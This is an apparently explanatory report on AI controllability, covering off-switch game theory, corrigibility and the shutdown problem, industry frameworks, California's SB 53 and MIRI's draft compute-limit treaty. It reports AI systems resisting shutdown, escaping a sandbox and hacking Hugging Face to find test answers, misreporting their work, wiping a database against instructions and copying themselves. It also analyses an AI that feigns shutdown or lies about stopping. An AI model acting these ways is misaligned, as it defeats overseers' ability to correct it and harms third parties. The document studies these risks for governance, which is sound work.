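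| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the robot is 95% confident that its action is right, it does better by going ahead than by asking a person who errs 10% of the time. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider all adults as unreliable as toddlers. It might be right about most things but catastrophically wrong about its goal, and by the same calculation it would ignore the people trying to correct it.

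Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain about what people want, because it then can't propose anything sensible. The more options it has, the more usefulness it loses for each gain in deference. The person is also the robot's only source of information in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and decide for itself.

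Even a person who makes no mistakes may not be enough to keep an AI controllable if the person and the AI know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the assistant knows which. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for version 2.0 is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes.

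If the assistant always asks before running code, users of version 1.0 refuse, because the code is equally likely to yield +3 or −5. Users of version 2.0 agree, because for them it is equally likely to yield +5 or −1. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, users can infer from a request that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75. So even though both sides want the same thing and neither makes a mistake, they do best when the assistant sometimes gives the user no chance to stop it. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, always asking would be best, with an average of 2.

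### Making an AI that doesn't mind

Another approach is to leave the AI's goal fixed and remove its reason to care about the off switch. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It would not deceive its makers to avoid correction, and would make sure any new AI it built was corrigible too.

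Soares and his co-authors considered rewarding an AI for being shut down. Suppose the AI expects a reward of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from stopping early. A bonus of 9 for stopping still leaves it with a reason to block its off switch, while a bonus of 11 gives it a reason to press the switch itself. A bonus of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, which according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues was the best result Soares and his co-authors could get. But an indifferent AI has no reason to repair a broken switch or to give up anything to keep one working.

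*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) showed how hard it is to meet all three conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his theorem, which concerns an agent that can affect whether someone presses its off button. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, such as that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

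The agent therefore needs to have no preference between stopping and continuing, and ordinary indifference isn't enough because a small change in what the agent stands to gain can end it. Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between stopping now with five coins and running for another hour and ending with eight. If the extra hour would leave it with nine coins instead, it prefers to keep running and has a reason to resist being stopped.

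Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it will run for another hour, it prefers ending with nine coins to ending with eight. But it has no preference between either result and stopping now, and extra coins don't give it one. He and his colleagues have trained simple simulated agents along these lines. This doesn't establish that the method would work on a leading model, since nobody writes such a model's preferences down as a list.

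*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions whether the theorem shows that shutting down AI would be catastrophically difficult. An agent can have a reason to prevent shutdown without being able to. Most of today's models run on computers whose owners can cut the power.

It may be hard to tell whether a shutdown has worked. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an AI's decision to obey from whether the AI and any agents working for it have actually stopped. For example, an AI could shut down on command after starting a copy elsewhere. Researchers can at least test whether an AI obeys. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, and cites experiments in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown.

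### Losing control by degrees

Under all of these definitions, people either have control or they don't, but many accidents are serious without being permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divide loss of control into three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

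Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI escaping control, but only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the cost. They rated each one for severity, meaning how many people it would affect and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt. They drew the line between deviation, the mildest category, and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, so none counts as deviation.

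Measuring harm in dollars makes a blackout comparable with a pandemic, but Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their two scales measure the same thing. Suppose an AI copied itself onto thousands of rented computers, resisted every attempt to remove it and did no damage for a year. It would be extremely persistent, but they would class it as deviation because its dollar cost was low. Von Wendt would regard it as the clearest possible case of uncontrollable AI.

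Stix and colleagues stress that their boundaries are rough and meant to help people discuss the subject, which could prevent some confusion. They describe a coding AI that wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything. One leading official definition arguably covers the incident, while another excludes it because people easily regained control. Under the three degrees, it would be a deviation. But a developer can't decide which model not to build based on a cost that becomes clear only after an accident.

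To prevent loss of control, Stix and colleagues focus on factors that people can decide in advance, because researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to it. These factors are where a company uses the AI, what resources it can reach and what it may do without approval. A coding agent, for example, might work on a game or a power grid, with or without internet access, and it might be free to delete files or have to ask first. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that a future AI might talk people into granting it more, and that even a perfectly aligned AI could malfunction.

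### Control through institutions

Some researchers argue that control depends more on an AI's surroundings than on the model itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a highly capable trading program cannot lose money if it has no access to an account. Companies can audit AI, monitor it and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong, as they do with other dangerous equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

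Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misuse. In *The newsletter at a glance*, they sum up one of their essays by comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. On this view, we can't judge whether a model is controllable without knowing what it will be used for.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave more weight to what has to change. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study how to measure it. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. In their account, institutions are a source of stability but will need "dramatic" change to keep working. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want to put resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks,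 at the centre.

They also criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, saying these people share the industry's belief in an all-powerful superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the 2025 essay, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and leave society less resilient. This is a drawback of the agreements that von Wendt and MIRI want, though it is worth accepting if the danger is as great as they think.

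Critics doubt that people will stay in charge so easily. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. Withholding power from an AI works only if the AI cannot obtain it by hacking or persuasion, and the dispute is about AIs that could.

Institutions might also give control away. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives its author's views, not the company's, imagines a business whose AI does almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and competitors have to follow. The AI doesn't have to disable its off switch for this to happen. People could still use the switch, but any company that did would fall behind its rivals.

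### Could two rivals get the same answer?

Suppose a Chinese inspector and an American company both assess whether a coding agent is controllable. The agent works unsupervised for days inside the company's network. The company would want to find it controllable, while the inspector's government might gain from the opposite finding. Each side would use any room for judgement in its own favour.

| Test of control | What both sides would examine | Would they agree? |
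|---|---|---|
| A proof that the program is harmless | The proof itself | Yes, but no leading model has one |
| Complete control with certainty | Whether any doubt remains | Yes, but every powerful model fails |
| Following orders as people intended | What the person giving the order meant | Often not |
| Willingness to accept shutdown | The model's goals and its confidence in them | No, because neither side can reliably read these |
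| Degree of damage | The cost of an accident and how long it lasted | Roughly, but only afterwards |
| Power and supervision | Permissions, records and staff | Largely, for one system at one company |

A proof that an AI is controllable would be the best evidence, because each side could check it on its own computers, just as a Soviet physicist could have repeated Teller's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But both sides would first have to agree on a precise definition of harm. If they banned every AI without such a proof, they would ban all the leading models, including those that people can easily switch off.

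Since neither side can read the agent's goals, they might press its off switch 1,000 times and count the failures. Both sides would agree on the count, and if it were zero, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate under the test conditions was below about 0.3%. But the agent might behave differently if it could tell a test from real work, or if it had more to gain by staying on. Von Wendt's definition concerns those situations, and neither side could safely create one with an AI that might succeed in staying on.

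Permissions are easier to inspect. Both sides could confirm that the agent had no internet access and could not spend money or start copies of itself. That would show how much power the company had given the agent, but not what the agent could do with more. The inspector would also have to trust the company not to change the permissions right after the inspection, for example by restoring internet access.

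## Loss of control in scientists' red lines, company policies and law

Scientists, companies and lawmakers have written definitions of loss of control, although there is not yet a test for it that rivals could share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This is close to von Wendt's idea of uncontrollable AI. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control.

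Once people had lost control in this sense, it would be too late to forbid anything. Most red lines, policies and laws therefore apply to something earlier or smaller, such as a dangerous skill or an accident with known damage. They cover different things, so the same event can count as loss of control under one text and as an ordinary test result under another.

### Red lines

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its 24 signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists also presented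 the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

| Beijing red line | What would cross it | Have models shown it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | An AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Copying, in tests that asked for it; fully autonomous improvement, apparently not |
| Power-seeking | An AI that acts to increase its power or influence unduly | Arguably |
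| Weapons | An AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Possibly; OpenAI has taken extra precautions over biology since 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | An AI able to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself | The skill, probably; damage on that scale, not publicly |
| Deception | An AI able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about the other four lines | Deception, yes; consistent success, unknown |

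The hardest case for the red line on cyberattacks came in July 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. Nobody had told them to leave it, but they found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

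The models acted on their own, but nobody has published a loss large enough to clearly count as what the statement calls "serious". Yet the line forbids an AI that is *able* to do such damage, so even a break-in that did little damage could be evidence that a model has crossed it. The power-seeking line is even vaguer. The models gained access that nobody had given them, but apparently only to score well on a test, and people could disagree about whether that was undue.

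In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly published models had created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had asked for the copies, while the Beijing line concerns copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". A strict reading would count the skill itself, since a model could use it unasked, while a lenient one would count only copying that nobody had requested. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

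The Beijing line on deception is the hardest to police, because a model that consistently fooled its designers would pass their tests. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because it was not always honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI caught this in testing, so the model had not consistently fooled its designers.

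The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Governments have not done so, with less than a month left. The call's website now lists more than 300 prominent supporters.

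The call does not choose the red lines, which is one reason so many people could sign it. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggests some, including bans on bioweapon design, mass surveillance and AI impersonation. Models can already pass for people in conversation and help to sift surveillance data, but a ban on either use would mainly restrict the people using AI and would not address whether the AI could escape their control.

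The campaign also suggests prohibiting AI that people cannot terminate immediately if they lose meaningful control over it. No company has reported a model it could not switch off. But during the July attack, OpenAI had a working off switch and did not know it needed to use it. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

### What the companies promise

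Companies describe the danger in more detail than the Beijing scientists did, but each one judges its own models. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and sorts models into three tiers.

A Tier 1 model can complete complicated tasks, though not as well as an expert, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to. A Tier 2 model is about as useful as an expert on long projects. It can also reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitors can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading human control.

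Both upper tiers require skill and stealth, so a model with mediocre skill but excellent stealth fits neither. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not assign a specific safeguard to each one.

OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on proxy tests for the real danger, experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and sometimes outside evaluations. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That precaution is essential for Tier 3, because nobody could expect positive proof that a model was evading every monitor.

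OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, addresses control by setting a threshold for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats autonomous replication only as a subject for further research.

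A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed test would trigger too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months of research would bring almost three years of progress before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and never specifies what counts as a generation or how many months "several" means. It proposes instead that development halt once an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months.

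OpenAI has loosened its policy too. It once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). This makes sense for a company that thinks restraint is pointless once a rival has gone ahead, as it was in the worked game. But if all developers adopted the same clause, each one's safeguards would be only as firm as those of the least careful developer.

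The July attack showed how much room the thresholds leave for interpretation. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development. For hacking, that level means finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacking well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, one level lower, at High. A more capable, unreleased model also took part. Each side could defend its rating, depending on how secure it thought the victims were.

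In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached Critical. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary, but paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

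OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current safeguards. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

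Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause.

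Under Anthropic's rewritten policy, two kinds of model raise questions of control. One has wide access to sensitive systems and is independent and stealthy enough to do great damage if its goals were bad. The other could greatly speed up research, including AI research. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies on a published safety roadmap and on risk reports with provision for outside review, and includes commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's log of revisions adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Rivals can't count on it to pause, because it is also free to continue.

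The first version of Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, came out in May 2024 and included a threshold for a model that could rent computers and keep copies of itself running. The second version, in 2025, dropped this threshold and added others for models that might deceive their operators. In the third version, published in September 2025, the trigger is a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out it significantly undermining human control. Google would at first have software monitor the model's written reasoning, but it accepts that it will need other methods once models can do the dangerous thinking without writing it down. Internal councils decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

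Google and OpenAI both act when they cannot rule out a risk. This is prudent, but it depends on how hard they try to rule it out. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines.

### What the law requires

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, wording that OpenAI later borrowed. The possible causes it mentions include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

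Signatories must assess this risk before they put a model on the market. Each company sets its own tiers of acceptable risk and must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The duty to report serious incidents is narrower, and generally covers only those that involve harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or basic rights, or a serious security breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

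Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one such incident. Loss of control that injured no one would not qualify on this ground, even if the model escaped for a month.

Lawmakers narrowed California's SB 53 late in its passage. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

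A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, even if no one has been harmed, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, because companies would otherwise have to report their own successful experiments in provoking deception.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, because nobody had died or been injured. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether that exclusion applies is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking but did not expect its models to escape. Even without the exclusion, someone would have had to show that the models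 had used deception against OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, although another part of the state's government had not counted it as a reportable loss of control. Bonta alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law. OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes.

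Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The effect of any of these bills would depend largely on how the regulator decided which models were dangerous.

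### A model that ignores an order to stop

Suppose a company is testing a coding model in a sandbox. An engineer tells it to stop halfway through a task. The model acknowledges the message but keeps editing files for three minutes, until the engineer cuts off its computing power. The model harms nobody, and the company never releases it.

| Text | Would this be loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
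| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | The engineer regained control within minutes |
| Beijing red lines | No | None of the five lines covers disobedience alone |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Unclear | It sets no lines, and the suggested ban turns on how fast is "immediately" |
| OpenAI's framework | A sign of the risk | The model did not "reliably" obey, but one refusal puts it in no tier |
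| Anthropic's policy | Not by itself | The company would have to judge how much damage such a model could do |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not by itself | The trigger also requires stealth and awareness of its situation |
| EU code of practice | A sign of the risk | The company should assess it, but without harm or a breach need not report it |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the model deceived nobody |

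None of these texts clearly counts the test as a loss of control that has already happened. The EU code and OpenAI's framework come closest, because they concern the ability to shut a model down and do not require an injury first. But cutting the power worked, and a company could argue that this is what reliable shutdown means. An engineer might reply that a model running on thousands of customers' computers would be harder to unplug.

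The three proposals in Congress would work differently. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator inside the company might see the test and ask for an explanation. The developer would owe no damages, because the model did nothing to a third party. The company would not need approval under the MONITOR Act, because it had already decided against a release.

If the model had instead told the engineer that it had stopped while secretly carrying on, it would have come closer to the Beijing red line on deception and Google's threshold for stealth. California law might require a report if the company had been testing the model's coding and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the company would not have to report the same behaviour if it had designed the test to see whether the model would lie about stopping.

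The texts also leave open why the model carried on. It might have misread the message, or a bug might have delayed it. It might also have worked out that stopping would prevent it from finishing, as some leading models seem to have done in the shutdown experiments that *ShutdownMod* cites. The engineer would see three minutes of disobedience in each case, but only the last explanation suggests that the model might resist harder if more were at stake.

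### Loose wording and its price

Regulators have a reason not to settle such questions in advance. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They defend laws like SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. After the Hugging Face attack, Governor Gavin Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

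Precisely worded rules can also fail. A rule against copying model weights to an outside computer would be easy to check, but it would not cover a model that persuaded an employee to copy them. A company can also train a model to pass any fixed test, perhaps without its engineers intending to.

Critics reply that flexibility leaves the important decisions with the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer can identify a risk without having to mitigate it. The attack on Hugging Face supports the critics on reporting. The law is meant to gather evidence about AI risks, but it did not require a report on this attack, one of the most informative incidents so far. The public learned about it because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it, and nobody knows how many companies have kept similar incidents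 quiet.

How tightly a rule should be worded may depend on what it triggers. A false alarm does little harm if the company only has to write a report, but a lot if it has to halt a large training run. California could require developers to report every model that knowingly ignored a stop instruction, harmful or not, and leave more room for judgement about which reports justify a pause. A rival that held back in return would still have to trust whoever made that judgement, who is now usually the company that built the model.

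## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its computing limits

If governments limited something inspectors could count, they would not have to trust a company's judgement of its own model. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, the institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty based on this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think might take decades.

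The draft defines superintelligence as AI so much better than people at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits how much computation goes into training a model and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In 1946, Lilienthal's advisers similarly wanted to treat any national uranium mine as a violation, whatever its owner intended.

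Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate in advance how much computation training will use, so the draft treaty limits that instead. The draft cites a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit left the two countries less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" tests would have.

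### The limits

The draft measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It also limits how many AI chips anyone may keep outside a monitored building, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training any model | 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
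| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Forbidden without a special exemption |
| Keeping AI chips together or on one network | 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the computing allowed for a new model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the maximum. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's maximum, and developers that exceed it only take on extra duties. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

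The limits on chips and training work together. At a realistic speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do modest training unobserved, but a forbidden run would be very slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in under three hours.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft treaty's computing limits are low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced the same kind of uncertainty, and most gave too little. Countries may be tempted to exceed limits set well below the danger point, as with the Copenhagen climate target, so the draft adds penalties, including a ban on selling AI chips to countries that stay out.

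An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could propose new limits. It could also exempt work such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10^24 operations, unless either country objected.

### Finding the chips

Anyone can copy an AI model onto a few hard drives, so under the draft treaty inspectors would track the hardware. They would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would also have to monitor the separate supply chain that China is building.

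Existing chips are harder to find. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Satellites can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, which uses as much power as a small city, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

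Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, since the draft lets people run existing models but restricts training new ones. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than when running a finished model, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that could reliably report their own use to a distrustful foreign government might take another two to five years to develop.

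Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the lower figure is right and inspectors find 99% of the chips, the remaining 1,000, assembled in one place, could complete a forbidden training run in about 12 days. A violator could also spread chips among many small sites and link them over the internet. The draft bans this, and MIRI published a study in April 2026 on how to detect it.

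The draft relies heavily on spies and informants. It encourages the two governments to use their own intelligence agencies and offers whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families. A country could also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Baruch had tried to rule out this kind of veto in the control of atomic weapons. The other side might treat a refusal as proof of cheating, but it would have to decide alone how to respond.

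### Countries that refuse to join

If the United States alone halted development, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore treats superintelligence built anywhere as a threat to every member.

Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, but they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed and there was credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or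 disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards, which Taiwan accepts although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

A fixed limit on computation becomes looser every year, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft assumes the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated the yearly gain at about sixfold. At that rate, after two years, a training run within the limit could match one that once needed 36 times as much computation.

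MIRI suggested the same month that the gain might be as high as 60-fold for catch-up progress, which reduces the computing needed to match an earlier model's abilities. The table shows how each rate would affect the draft's limits if progress continued.

| Yearly gain | What the same limit permits after two years | Time until 10^24 operations do the work of 10^26 | H100s that do the work of 16 after two years |
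|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 times as much | 4.2 years | Fewer than 2 |
| Sixfold | 36 times as much | 2.6 years | Less than half of one |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | 1.1 years | Less than a hundredth of one |

The last column is the most troubling for inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. At a sixfold yearly gain, after two years one to five home computers could do what the draft originally allowed only to a cluster worth half a million dollars. Inspectors would have to monitor ordinary households to keep the original protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

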